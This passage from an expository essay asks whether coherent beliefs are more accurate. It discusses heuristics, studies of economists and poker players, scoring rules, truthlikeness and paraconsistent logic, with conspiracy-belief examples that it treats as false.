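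They also looked at preference reversals. Suppose a woman would rather have lottery ticket A than ticket B, but prices A at $3 and B at $5. A trader could sell her B for $5, swap it for A, which she prefers, and buy A back for $3. She would end up with no ticket and $2 less. Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, only four tested whether they left people worse off. In one of these experiments, reversals fell from 33% of choices to fewer than 5% after nine rounds of trading.

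Arkes and colleagues found very little when they searched for work on other kinds of incoherence, so they asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed imaginary bets as if two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all.

Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence that incoherence harms people does not show that it is harmless, since hardly anyone had looked. The trading experiments can also count against their view, because participants who lost money through incoherent preferences soon changed them. Most of this research is about choices and money, but incoherence could make a person's beliefs less accurate even if no trader ever took advantage of it.

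### Too many beliefs to check

Arkes and colleagues also argue that full coherence is impossible for people. Suppose someone knows 150 people and has 20 beliefs about each. That makes 3,000 beliefs, which form 3,000 × 2,999 / 2 = 4,498,500 pairs. At one second per pair, checking them all would take about 156 eight-hour days. (Arkes and colleagues say it would take over six years, but this is a slip.)

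Checking pairs would also miss inconsistencies that arise only among three or more beliefs. 3,000 beliefs form about 4.5 billion sets of three, and checking these at the same speed would take more than 600 years of full-time work, before checking any larger sets.

People could check for coherence only among the beliefs that matter for the question at hand. Arkes and colleagues reply that people would first have to work out which beliefs those are. But people seem to do this reasonably well without searching through everything they believe. For example, someone who hears that Diana's driver was sober doesn't need to review their own beliefs about copper.

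This argument excuses people for being incoherent, but it doesn't show that coherence has no value. Nobody can have a true belief about every question either, and we don't conclude from this that truth is unimportant. The argument does make the advice "be fully coherent" useless, and people still have to decide how much effort coherence is worth.

Coherence sometimes deserves a lot of weight. Arkes and colleagues describe experiments in which male fish watched their rivals fight. If a fish sees one rival beat a second and the second beat a third, it can infer that the first would beat the third, and avoid attacking the strongest. Keeping its judgments in a consistent order gives the fish knowledge it would otherwise have to get by fighting.

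### Rules of thumb that produce incoherence

People often use rules of thumb, which give quick answers from little information. A good rule can lead to choices that look inconsistent. Arkes and colleagues adapt an example from the economist Amartya Sen about a polite dinner guest. He takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when two are left. So he prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. But if we describe his option in the first case as "taking the last apple", his preferences are consistent. A better example would remain incoherent however we described the options.

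In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Thorstad gives the example of someone buying a car. The buyer compares the three cars below two at a time, and all three are automatics.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

The simplest rule is to buy the cheaper car and consider safety only if the prices are equal. This ranks C first, then B, then A. It is coherent but silly, because the buyer would give up three stars of safety to save a dollar. A more sensible rule is to buy the safer car if the prices differ by less than $1,000, and the cheaper car otherwise. A and B differ by $400, so the buyer chooses A, the safer car. B and C differ by $800, so she chooses B. But A and C differ by $1,200, so she chooses C, the cheaper one. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

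Thorstad thinks the second rule usually leads to better decisions, even though it can produce circular preferences. But this example is about choosing cars, and a choice can be good or bad without being accurate or inaccurate. Thorstad needs an example about beliefs to show that people must sometimes give up coherence for accuracy.

The longer article, *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, gives the example of judging which of two cities is larger from several clues, such as whether each has an airport or is a national capital. A rule called "take the best" checks the clues in order, starting with the most reliable, and picks the city that wins on the first clue where the two differ. This often works well, but a single misleading clue at the top of the list can decide the answer. "Take the two best" is more cautious and stops only when one city has won on two more clues than the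 other. Here are Thorstad's scores for three cities, with the most reliable clue first.

| | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clue 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Clue 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clue 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clue 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A and B tie on clue 1, B wins clue 2, and A wins the other three, so A ends up two ahead. C beats B on clue 1, but B wins the next three and is then two ahead. C beats A on the first two clues, and the comparison stops there. So the person ends up believing that A is bigger than B, B is bigger than C, and C is bigger than A, which can't all be true.

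We can compare this rule with "take the best", and with a third rule that counts all five clues every time.

| Rule | Clues checked in all | Beliefs, from largest to smallest | Right out of 3 if the true order is A, B, C | Right out of 3 if the true order is C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 4 | C, B, A | 0 | 3 |
| Take the two best | 11 | A circle | 2 | 1 |
| Count every clue | 15 | A, B, C | 3 | 0 |

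For the other four orders, the first two rules do equally well. So in this example the incoherent rule is more accurate on average if the order A, B, C is more likely than C, B, A. This is plausible because A beats B and B beats C on most of the clues, but it depends on how much more reliable the top clues are than the rest. Thorstad doesn't measure that difference, but argues that "take the two best" and its more cautious variants should be more accurate because they come closer to counting every clue, a method other researchers have found to predict well in many settings.

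Counting every clue gives coherent beliefs here, although with other scores it can produce circular ones too. It takes almost four times as many steps as "take the best". Someone with enough time could have both accuracy and coherence in this example, so only a person who must stop early has to choose between them.

### Where the trade-off comes from

Thorstad says that this trade-off occurs often, though not always, and identifies two sources of it. One is that people use a variety of methods. No rule of thumb works well everywhere, so people do better with several, but different rules can give different answers to the same question.

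Suppose Nadia buys cereal every week for her Aunt Edna. The first time, she thinks hard about what Edna would like and picks a muesli. After that she relies on memory. The muesli box gradually shrinks and its price rises, and Nadia notices but doesn't reconsider her choice. After some months she thinks it through again and decides that Edna would prefer granola. Nothing about the cereals or Edna has changed since the week before, when Nadia believed that Edna would prefer muesli. If she had used "take the best" every week, with quality as the top clue, she would have been consistent but would still be buying muesli that Edna no longer wanted.

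Thorstad says that Nadia's two judgments conflict with her belief that Edna's tastes haven't changed since last week. But Nadia doesn't have to hold both judgments at once. When she decides on granola, she can conclude that she was wrong the week before. She lacks response consistency, but her beliefs may still be coherent at every moment. The example about cities is stronger, because someone could reach all three judgments in one afternoon and keep them.

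The other source of incoherence is complexity. A person who can use many kinds of information can't use all of it every time, so she has to choose how much to consider for each question. "Take the two best" uses five clues to compare A and B but only two to compare A and C, which creates the circle. Thorstad suggests that complexity is also why scientists have found more incoherence in humans than in other animals. A creature that always followed one simple rule would have fewer ways to contradict itself, but it would often be wrong.

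This view is compatible with the theorem that every incoherent set of credences has a more accurate coherent alternative. The theorem compares sets of credences but doesn't account for the work of producing them. Suppose Omar has an hour to prepare for a quiz. He could spend it finding and removing a small incoherence in his opinions about rivers, or reading an article that would correct ten of his false beliefs. A more accurate coherent set of credences exists either way, but reading the article may improve his accuracy more than removing the incoherence would.

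Thorstad asks how people who think that rationality requires coherence could respond. They could say that limited reasoners break a rule when they are incoherent, but often ought to break it. They could insist that people be coherent however much accuracy they lose, which makes it harder to explain why anyone should care about being rational. Or they could say that coherence is one good among several, but then they need to explain how much accuracy is worth giving up for it.

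The third position is the easiest to combine with Thorstad's argument. People give up money for their health without thinking money is worthless, and someone who gives up coherence for accuracy can likewise lose something of value. A veritist would say that Omar loses nothing of value if he ends up with more accurate beliefs. A defender of the third position would give Omar the same advice as the veritist, so we can't use that advice to decide which of them is right.

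### Economists and prostate cancer

If incoherence makes people less accurate, or comes from habits that do, coherent people should be more accurate. Berg and colleagues tested this by interviewing 133 men, nearly all economists, at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. They chose economists partly because training in statistics should make their answers less noisy than other people's.

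To measure accuracy, the interviewer asked how likely an American man is to be diagnosed with prostate cancer in his lifetime, and how likely he is to die of it. The published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%. To measure coherence, the interviewer asked about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. He told the men that 5% of American men in their fifties without symptoms test positive and that 2.5% have the disease. He then asked how likely a man with a positive result is to have cancer, and how likely a man with cancer is to get a positive result.

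Of 1,000 such men, 50 test positive and 25 have cancer. If 17 men both test positive and have cancer, then 34% of those who test positive have cancer, and 68% of those with cancer test positive. Whatever that number is, the first percentage must be half the second, because 50 is twice 25. Answers of 20% and 40% are therefore coherent even though both are too low. The average answers were 47% and 72%, which are not coherent.

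Berg and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between incoherence and inaccuracy among 125 of the men. The 24 men whose answers were perfectly coherent were, if anything, less accurate. Their inaccuracy averaged 1.26 on the study's scale, against 0.90 for the others, though chance could explain a difference of that size. The two least accurate men in the sample were both perfectly coherent.

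Berg and colleagues calculate that they had a 97% chance of detecting a link if the true correlation was one third, so a strong link is unlikely in this group. A weak one is still possible, because with 125 people, a result of −0.04 is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.13.

### Poker players

Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, looked for a link between the two in a setting where the right answers are certain. They asked 45 people who had never played poker, 37 amateurs and 186 experts how many times various kinds of flop, the three shared cards that the dealer turns over in Texas hold'em poker, would occur in 1,000 deals. They also asked the same questions about coloured balls in an urn, with the same right answers.

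The questions came in sets of three that covered every possibility. For example, the three cards can be all one suit (about 5% of the time), two suits (about 55%) or three suits (about 40%). The probabilities must add up to 1, so the distance between a person's total and 1 measures incoherence. The sum of the gaps between the person's answers and the right ones measures inaccuracy. Someone who answers 10%, 50% and 50% has an incoherence of 0.10 and an inaccuracy of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.20.

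Comparing these two numbers would have been a mistake. A person's total can be wrong only if some of her answers are wrong, so on the same three questions, her incoherence cannot exceed her inaccuracy. Suppose two people guess at random. One says 5%, 55% and 40%, and the other says 90%, 90% and 90%. The first looks coherent and accurate and the second looks neither, although they are equally ignorant. If we tested many people like this, coherence and accuracy would be correlated even though nobody knew anything.

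Zhu and colleagues therefore measured a person's coherence on one set of questions and accuracy on another, because someone who guesses luckily on one set is no more likely to do so on the other. The six sets, three about cards and three about balls, gave 30 such comparisons for each group.

| Group | People | Comparisons with a significant positive correlation | Comparisons with a significant negative correlation |
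|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 45 | 25 of 30 | 0 |
| Amateurs | 37 | 16 of 30 | 0 |
| Experts | 186 | 27 of 30 | 0 |

The average correlation was positive in all three groups. Experts were also more coherent and more accurate than the others. But poker experience doesn't seem to explain the link, since the link appeared among people who had never played and hardly changed when Zhu and colleagues adjusted for how often people had played in the past year.

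Other measures of incoherence gave weaker results. One was how often people judged a narrow category more likely than a wider one that includes it, such as judging three cards of the same rank more likely than three cards of different suits. (Three cards of the same rank are always of different suits.) People who made fewer of these errors tended to be more accurate, but the average correlation was 0.14 for novices, 0.18 for amateurs and 0.24 for experts, and only the experts' was clearly above zero.

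### Why more thought might improve both

Zhu and colleagues explain the link with a model in which people estimate probabilities by imagining examples. Someone who wants to know how often a flop is all of one suit imagines *N* flops and counts the number, *M*, that are. She doesn't just answer *M*/*N*, because a few examples are poor evidence. She moves her answer towards one half:

estimate = (*M* + β) / (*N* + 2β)

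The number β determines how far she moves her estimate, and Zhu and colleagues set it to 1. If she imagines one flop and it isn't all of one suit, her estimate is (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or about 0.33. If she imagines ten flops and none is all of one suit, her estimate is (0 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 0.08. The adjustment matters less as she imagines more flops.

The table shows the average estimates the model gives for the three kinds of flop.

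| Flops imagined | One suit (truth 0.05) | Two suits (truth 0.55) | Three suits (truth 0.40) | Total | Sum of gaps from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

As the number of imagined flops grows, the total gets closer to 1 and each estimate gets closer to the truth. So people who imagine more examples will tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these people may have more mental capacity or be more motivated.

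They then used the model to simulate the survey of economists. It predicted a correlation of only 0.09 between coherence and accuracy, which a survey of that size would detect only 21% of the time. So if the model is right, Berg and colleagues were likely to find nothing, which explains how both studies could be sound. The simulation doesn't show that there is a link among economists, because a survey would also usually find nothing if there were none.

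The model also assumes that the imagined examples come from the true probabilities. That is reasonable for cards, since everyone in the study knew what was in the deck, but less so for politics or history. If everything someone has read about Diana's death came from one conspiracy website, imagining more examples would make their credences more coherent without bringing them closer to the truth. Zhu and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether the link between coherence and accuracy holds where nobody can calculate the right answers.

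### Giving more weight to coherent people

Some researchers use coherence to decide whose opinions to trust. Suppose Quinn and Sam estimate how likely it is that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Quinn says 0.9, 0.1 and 1. Sam says 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, which is incoherent because the first two should add up to the third. The coherent estimates nearest to Sam's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7. Averaging Quinn's 0.9 and Sam's corrected 0.4 gives 0.65 for Armstrong. Giving Sam a fifth of Quinn's weight because he was incoherent gives 0.82, which is closer to the truth.

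In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues tested this method on data from earlier experiments. In one set, 58 students answered general-knowledge questions like these. In another, 2,858 people worked out probabilities from statistics about two imaginary species of turtle. Weighting people by coherence reduced the average error by up to 21.4% in the first set and 38.0% in the second, compared with a plain average.

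These are the best results from many versions of the method, and they come from measuring coherence and accuracy on the same answers. Using the same answers is fine if we only want better estimates, since we can check coherence before we know the truth, but it doesn't show that coherent people are generally more accurate. When Collins and colleagues based the weights on people's answers to other questions, the improvement was much smaller, and for some of the general-knowledge data it almost disappeared.

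They think the method works in two ways. In the turtle problems, people had to apply the rules of probability to find the answer, so following the rules made them accurate. In the general-knowledge questions, coherence was a sign that someone knew the answer, and it was a better sign when related questions were far apart. A student who sees all the questions about the moon together can make her answers coherent without knowing who landed there first. If she sees them far apart, she will probably be coherent only if she knows.

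But some people are coherent because they have no idea what the answer is. A few participants answered 0.5 to every question about the turtles, which was perfectly coherent given how the problems were set up. The method gave these answers a lot of weight, and this made some group estimates worse. It can also give too much weight to people who are certain of the same wrong answer throughout.

### What a correlation can show

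The evidence suggests that coherent people are somewhat more accurate in some tasks, and that the link can be too weak to notice in others. This partly supports the idea that coherence is a sign of accuracy, but it doesn't show that people would become much more accurate by making themselves more coherent. In the model, coherence and accuracy improve together because more thought improves both. Someone who gave the estimates in the first row of the table above could make them add up to 1 by subtracting 0.11 from each, but the gaps from the truth would fall only from 0.40 to 0.38. If she imagined ten flops instead of one, they would fall to 0.10.

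A correlation between coherence and accuracy also can't show whether coherence is a virtue in its own right. Even if coherent people were nearly always more accurate, we still wouldn't know whether coherence makes someone a better thinker than an equally accurate person who lacks it. If there were no correlation, people like Anna and Ben would be easy to find, but we would still have to decide whether Ben was the worse thinker.

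## What is left to compare when accuracy is held fixed

Anna and Ben are equally accurate in the sense that each has eight true beliefs out of ten. But two people with the same number of false beliefs can differ in how wrong they are, and if two sets of credences score the same given the actual facts, their scores might have differed had the facts been different. Whether the person who contradicts himself is the worse thinker therefore depends partly on what "equally accurate" means.

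### The same number of false beliefs

Kate believes both that Diana was murdered and that Diana faked her death and is still alive. Leo believes that Diana was murdered and that NASA staged the Moon landings. According to the official accounts, each of them has two false beliefs, but only Kate's beliefs contradict each other.

The tie can break if we also count what follows from their beliefs. Anyone murdered is dead, so both are committed to the truth that Diana is dead. But Kate is also committed to the falsehood that Diana is alive. If a truth scores +1 and a falsehood −2, these consequences add 1 to the other person's score and subtract 1 from Kate's.

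| Claim | True? | Kate | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana was murdered | No | −2 | −2 |
| Diana faked her death | No | −2 | |
| NASA staged the Moon landings | No | | −2 |
| Diana is dead | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| Diana is alive | No | −2 | |
| Total | | −5 | −3 |

This isn't quite fair to Kate, because the table includes consequences of the theories about Diana but not of the theory about the Moon. If we add "Nobody walked on the Moon in 1969", which only Leo believes, he scores −5 too.

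We could try to be fair by counting every consequence. Karl Popper proposed something similar in the 1960s to explain how one false scientific theory could be closer to the truth than another. On his account, a theory is closer to the truth if it has more true consequences without more false ones, or fewer false consequences without fewer true ones (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Truthlikeness*, 2001). In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory by this test.

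The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* sets out the first half of the proof. Suppose that a false theory *A* entails a truth *t* that another false theory *B* doesn't entail. *A* also entails some falsehood *f*, so it entails "*t* and *f*", which is false. *B* doesn't entail "*t* and *f*", because then it would entail *t*. So *A* has a false consequence that *B* lacks, as well as a true one. A similar argument shows that a false theory can't have fewer false consequences without also having fewer true ones.

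Comparing the total numbers of true and false claims that each forecast entails doesn't help either. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster says it is cold, rainy and windy, and another says it is cold, dry and still. The first makes one mistake and the second makes three. There are eight possible combinations of these features, so there are 2⁸ = 256 different claims about which combinations might be the actual one. Each forecast entails the 128 claims that allow for the weather it describes. Of those, the 64 that also allow for the actual weather are true, and the other 64 are false. The two forecasters therefore tie, though the first is plainly closer to the truth.

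Some philosophers therefore count only relevant consequences, such as "it is hot". But their accounts of which consequences are relevant tend to depend on the language used to state the theory. In Kate's case, "Diana is alive" seems more relevant than "Diana is alive or copper conducts electricity", though we can't establish that by logic alone.

Beliefs are also hard to count. Treanor (2013), in *The Measure of Knowledge*, quotes the philosopher Michael Williams, who asks whether someone who believes that his dog is in the garden also believes that it is not in the house, not in the basement and not in Siberia. He might have one belief or a great many. Treanor adds that if there are infinitely many truths, an adult is ignorant of just as many as she was when she was ten, although she knows more now.

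Treanor concludes that how much someone knows is different from how many truths she knows. *Perspectivalism About Knowledge and Error* (Treanor 2019) makes the same point about error. He compares error to harm, since a person who has done more harms than another may still have done less harm. On this view, Leo and Kate may not be equally inaccurate, even though each has two false beliefs. Leo could be further from the truth, because a staged Moon landing would require a far larger deception than a murder.

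We can also compare false beliefs by how different the world would have to be for them to be true. In the weather example, we can count the features a forecast gets wrong. If a forecast leaves a feature open, we can average over the possibilities. "Hot and rainy" allows for wind or no wind, so it gets either zero or one feature wrong, for an average of 0.5.

This method can't give Kate's two beliefs a joint score, because there is no possible situation in which both are true and so nothing to average. We could score the beliefs separately and add the results, but that would again ignore the conflict between them. So if we measure accuracy by how close a person's whole picture of the world is to the truth, Kate and Leo don't tie, because Kate has no score.

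### The same score in the actual world

Credences are easier to compare. Carl had credence 0.8 that Diana was murdered and 0.6 that she faked her death, while Finn had credences of 1 and 0. These are their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| What happened | Carl: 0.8 and 0.6 | Finn: 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| She was murdered | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| She faked her death | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 |

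If neither theory is true, Carl and Finn are equally inaccurate. But Carl could have found credences that were sure to be more accurate than his own, while Finn could not, because no credences are more accurate than Finn's if Diana was murdered.

A veritist who looks only at the actual scores will say Carl and Finn have done equally badly. The draft paper *Getting it Right* describes the underlying thought that we want our beliefs to be rational or well supported only because we think this makes them more likely to be true. Once we know that neither theory is true, Carl's incoherence hasn't left him any further from the truth than Finn is.

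A veritist could instead say that Carl was in a worse position before the facts came in, but whether he was depends on the evidence. Carl's score is worse than Finn's by 0.40 if Diana was murdered and better by 1.20 if she faked her death, so Carl had the better expected score if the evidence made a faked death more than a third as likely as a murder.

Ties of this kind also depend on the measure. The flag of Suriname has one star. Suppose one person is certain that it has two and another is certain that it has three. Both have a Brier score of 1 + 1 = 2, even though two is closer to one than three is. The philosopher Graham Oddie, whose example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts, objects that the usual measures don't reflect this difference. Someone who divides her credence equally between two stars and three even gets a better (lower) Brier score, 1.5, although Oddie thinks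 that the person who is certain of two is closer to the truth.

### The same score in every possible case

On most of the accuracy measures that epistemologists use, a coherent person's score and an incoherent person's score will differ for at least one way the facts could turn out. We therefore can't isolate coherence by comparing two such people whose scores would match whatever the facts were.

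This is because these measures are strictly proper, which means that when expected inaccuracy is calculated using a coherent set of credences, that set has a lower expected inaccuracy than any other set about the same claims, coherent or not. Pruss (2021) uses this definition in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*. The proof takes four steps.

1. Let *p* be a coherent set of credences and *c* a different set about the same claims. Suppose that they are equally inaccurate in every possible case *w*, so that *I*(*c*, *w*) = *I*(*p*, *w*).
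2. To find the inaccuracy that *p* expects from either set, multiply the set's inaccuracy in each case by the probability that *p* gives to that case, and add up the results.
3. Since the two sets are equally inaccurate in every case, *p* expects them to be equally inaccurate.
4. But strict propriety implies that *p* expects *c* to be more inaccurate. So there can be no such *c*.

The same argument shows that no *c* can do at least as well as *p* in every case, because then *c*'s expected inaccuracy, calculated using *p*, would be no greater than *p*'s own. This is one half of the main theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). The other half is the dominance result, which needs a further assumption, usually that the score never jumps when credences change slightly. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) looks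 for the weakest assumption that is enough to prove the dominance result.

Two people with different incoherent credences can be equally accurate whether a claim is true or false. Credences of 0.7 in the claim and 0.4 in its negation have a Brier score of 0.25 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false, and so do credences of 0.6 and 0.3. No coherent pair of credences has both of these scores.

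So a veritist who uses a strictly proper measure never has to choose between a coherent and an incoherent person who are equally accurate in this sense. That doesn't prove coherence has no value of its own. A triangle with three equal sides always has three equal angles, but these are still different properties. Likewise, coherence and a certain pattern of scores might always occur together and both be valuable. The proof shows only that we can't vary coherence while holding the whole pattern of scores fixed.

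A critic could reply that the measure was chosen to favour coherence. If we measure inaccuracy by adding up the gaps between credences and truth values without squaring them, credences of 0.8 and 0.4 in a claim and its negation do as well as the coherent credences 0.7 and 0.3. Both pairs score 0.6 if the claim is true and 1.4 if it is false. On the Brier score, which squares the gaps, the coherent pair is more accurate in both cases, scoring 0.18 and 0.98 against 0.20 and 1.00. Anyone who uses the proof to argue against an independent value for coherence therefore needs a reason to prefer strictly proper measures.

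Joyce argued in 2009 that a measure of accuracy should give every coherent set of credences a higher expected accuracy than any rival set, when the expectation is calculated from those credences themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument. For any coherent set of credences, he claimed, there is some evidence to which it is the only rational response. If a measure gave another set equal expected accuracy, a person could rationally switch to that set, so the original wouldn't be the only rational response. This argument assumes that coherent credences can be uniquely rational, which someone who doubts the importance of coherence may not accept.

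Strict propriety also fails if the importance of a claim depends on the facts. The proof still works when some claims get more weight than others, as in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020), if the weights are fixed. But the philosopher Ben Levinstein points out that someone's well-being may matter a great deal to me if I fall in love with them and hardly at all if we never meet. He shows that if the weights change in this way, the measure is no longer strictly proper, and the dominance argument for coherent credences fails too.

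With plain beliefs, a consistent person and an inconsistent one can get the same accuracy score whatever happens. The lottery player who believes that each of the 100 tickets will lose scores 97 whichever ticket wins. So does someone whose only beliefs are 97 trivial logical truths, such as "Either it is raining or it isn't". The second person is consistent, but she has learned nothing about the world, and most of us would rather have the lottery player's beliefs.

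Ben's pair can't tie with a consistent set in this way if a false belief loses more points than a true one gains. His pair scores −1 whatever happened to Diana, but the beliefs in any consistent set could all be true, and the set would then score zero or more.

### Three believers

A third believer, Vera, believes that a secret society governs every country and that it has staged every major news event since 1960. Her theory is consistent, and we can imagine her filling in the details with great care. Both of her beliefs are false, so she ties with Kate and Leo on a simple count of true and false beliefs. The views compare the three differently.

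| View | Kate: murder and faked death | Leo: murder and staged Moon landings | Vera: every major event is staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of errors matters | Two errors | Two errors | Two errors |
| Only the amount of error matters | Less wrong than Vera | Less wrong than Vera | Worst |
| Coherence is a requirement | Breaks it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Integration is good in itself | Beliefs conflict | Beliefs are unrelated | Best in this respect |
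| Coherence is a sign of truth | At least one belief must be false | No sign either way | Little sign of truth if somebody made the theory up |
| Limited reasoners may tolerate incoherence | Depends on whether her methods usually work | Same question | Same question |

A veritist can also criticise Kate, but not Leo or Vera, for holding a pair of beliefs that was certain to score below zero. She could have known that suspending judgment on both would be better. Kolodny, who thinks we mistake bad responses to evidence for incoherence, would criticise all three for believing things their evidence doesn't support.

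Even people who think limited reasoners may tolerate incoherence can criticise Kate. A person with thousands of beliefs can't compare them all, but Kate's conflicting beliefs are about the same woman on the same night, and she could compare them in a second. She has less excuse than someone whose conflicting beliefs are about unrelated subjects.

It is not obvious that Kate is a worse thinker than Vera, because Vera gets a lot wrong and little would change her mind. Many people will probably rank Kate last of the three at first, but that reaction is hard to trust. We can see what is wrong with Kate's beliefs at a glance, whereas we have to know something about the world to see what is wrong with Vera's.

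A fairer test would change whether the beliefs conflict and nothing else. Suppose Kate has a sister, Maeve, who believes both that Elvis Presley was murdered and that he faked his death. The sisters got their four beliefs from four equally unreliable websites. If each had read one of the other's websites in place of one of her own, Kate might believe that Diana was murdered and that Elvis faked his death, and Maeve that Elvis was murdered and that Diana faked her death. Between them they would have the same four false beliefs on the same bad evidence, but neither would contradict herself.

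If contradicting oneself is a fault in itself, both sisters would have been better in one respect if they had swapped websites. A defender of structural requirements can accept this, but it is hard to see the swap as much of an intellectual improvement, since neither sister would have become more careful or better informed. If Kate seemed much worse than Leo at first, that may be because we took her contradiction as a sign of carelessness, and she would be just as careless after the swap.

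### Faults that remain

Kate's contradiction has some disadvantages that don't depend on how many of her beliefs are true. One is that she could discover it without learning anything new about Diana. The blog post *Are Contradictions So Bad?* (2008) quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who says that we learn from such a discovery, first, that some of our beliefs are false. Most people already know this, as the preface writer does. Kate would also learn where to look for a false belief, which is more useful.

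She still wouldn't learn that both beliefs are false. If she gave up only one, she would still have a false belief, and so would Leo if he read a good book about the Moon landings. Leo has to do more work to find his mistake, but the book would also tell him what actually happened.

The post also warns against letting old beliefs decide what to believe next. Someone who thinks the world is 6,000 years old doesn't have a reason, just from that belief, to reject the claim that it is over a billion years old. She should give up the old belief instead. If she accepts the new claim before she has managed to do that, she becomes inconsistent, but she has one true belief where she had none.

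Kate's beliefs also have a practical disadvantage. She could hire a detective to find Diana's killer or to find Diana, but each search would be pointless if the other made sense. Leo can write to the police about Diana and to NASA about the Moon without the two actions conflicting. This makes Kate's beliefs a worse guide to action, but it may not make her a worse thinker. It isn't always a disadvantage either, because a person who can act on all her false beliefs at once, as Vera can, may do more harm than one who can't decide what to do.

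### Does a contradiction entail everything?

In standard logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Kate's beliefs commit her to both "Diana is dead" and "Diana is not dead", so any conclusion can be derived from them in a few steps.

1. Diana is dead.
2. So Diana is dead or the Moon is made of cheese.
3. Diana is not dead.
4. So the Moon is made of cheese.

We could put any claim in place of the cheese, because anything follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this rule "explosion". If people ought to believe whatever follows from their beliefs, Kate ought to believe everything, while Leo and Vera have no such problem. Explosion therefore seems to explain why a contradiction is worse than an ordinary mistake.

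Graham Priest argues against this in an essay in *The Law of Non-Contradiction* (Priest, Beall and Armour-Garb 2004). He first denies that rational people must believe everything that follows from their beliefs. In the preface paradox, for example, the writer can rationally hold all her beliefs without believing the contradiction that follows from them together.

Priest also rejects the rule that everything follows from a contradiction. Aristotle knew that some arguments with inconsistent premises are invalid, and the earliest defender of the rule Priest knows of is William of Soissons, in twelfth-century Paris. Medieval logicians disagreed about the rule, and it became standard only after Boole, Frege and others developed modern logic in the nineteenth century.

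In the alternative Priest describes, a claim can be true, false, both or neither. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. Suppose that "Diana is dead" were both true and false. Line 2 would be true because its first half is true, and line 3 would be true because "Diana is dead" is also false. But the Moon would still not be made of cheese, so the step to line 4 is invalid. Logics that reject explosion are called paraconsistent.

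Priest thinks that some contradictions are true, and his main example is the sentence "This sentence is not true". He doesn't claim that Diana is both dead and not dead. A person can also reject explosion without believing that any contradiction is true. She may only want a logic that also works for inconsistent stories or information.

The drawback is that we rely on the step from lines 2 and 3 to line 4 all the time. If either the driver or the guard lied, and the driver didn't, we conclude that the guard did. Priest replies that this kind of reasoning fails only when a claim is both true and false. The reasoning rarely leads us astray, so such claims must be rare.

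That reply gives him a reason to criticise Kate after all. If true contradictions are rare, someone who contradicts herself is probably wrong about something, which is why Priest calls inconsistency a "rational black mark". But this criticism is about the truth of her beliefs, so a veritist can make it too. It doesn't distinguish Kate from Leo and Vera if we already know all three are wrong.

People who keep standard logic can also deny that Kate ought to believe in the cheese. Logic determines what follows from her beliefs, and if the result is absurd, she can give up one of them. Explosion then shows that she must give up a belief, which was already clear from the contradiction.

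Explosion is also a bad way to rank people. In the weather example, it would commit a forecaster who said it was both hot and cold to all 256 claims, of which 128 are false. A consistent but false forecast that describes the weather completely has only 64 false consequences. But explosion would also commit Kate, Ben and the careful preface writer to every falsehood, so we could not use it to distinguish a foolish contradiction from a reasonable one.

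### Who is easier to correct?

Kate may have one advantage over Vera in that someone can show Kate she is wrong without first persuading her of any new facts. Priest describes how a thoughtful believer in a flat Earth answers objections. If people say that ships have sailed round the world, he answers that the ships went in a circle on a flat surface. If they mention the view from space, he says that light doesn't travel in straight lines up there, or that the CIA invented space flight. His views are consistent, but Priest thinks they are irrational because the believer keeps inventing new claims to rescue them.

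Vera can do the same, since she can treat any evidence against her theory as one more thing the secret society has staged. Explosion seemed to show that a contradiction lets a person conclude anything. Vera's theory is consistent, but it lets her explain away any evidence against it, and this may be the more serious problem in practice.

Kate won't necessarily be easy to correct, though. She can remove the contradiction by inventing a claim, for example that Diana faked her death in 1997 and was murdered a year later. She would have to give up the idea that Diana is still alive, but she could keep the murder and the faked death. If a falsehood scores −2, her two original beliefs scored −4, and the murder, the faked death and the new date together score −6.

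Kate might also accept a correction without giving anything up. If a friend tells her that Diana died in an accident, she may add that to what she already believes. Priest considers the objection that if contradictions were acceptable, nobody could criticise anyone, because people could agree with every objection and keep their original views. He answers that only some contradictions are acceptable, and that we have to judge each one on its merits. This is a good answer for someone who thinks about which contradictions to accept, but Kate hasn't noticed that her beliefs contradict each other.

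The points so far are arguments rather than empirical findings. Priest's flat-earther is an example of how a consistent view can resist criticism, but it isn't evidence of how often people with contradictory beliefs change their minds. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who hold equally many false beliefs with equal confidence, only some of whom contradict themselves. They would then give everyone the same correction and check later whether people had dropped their false beliefs or only added a true one.

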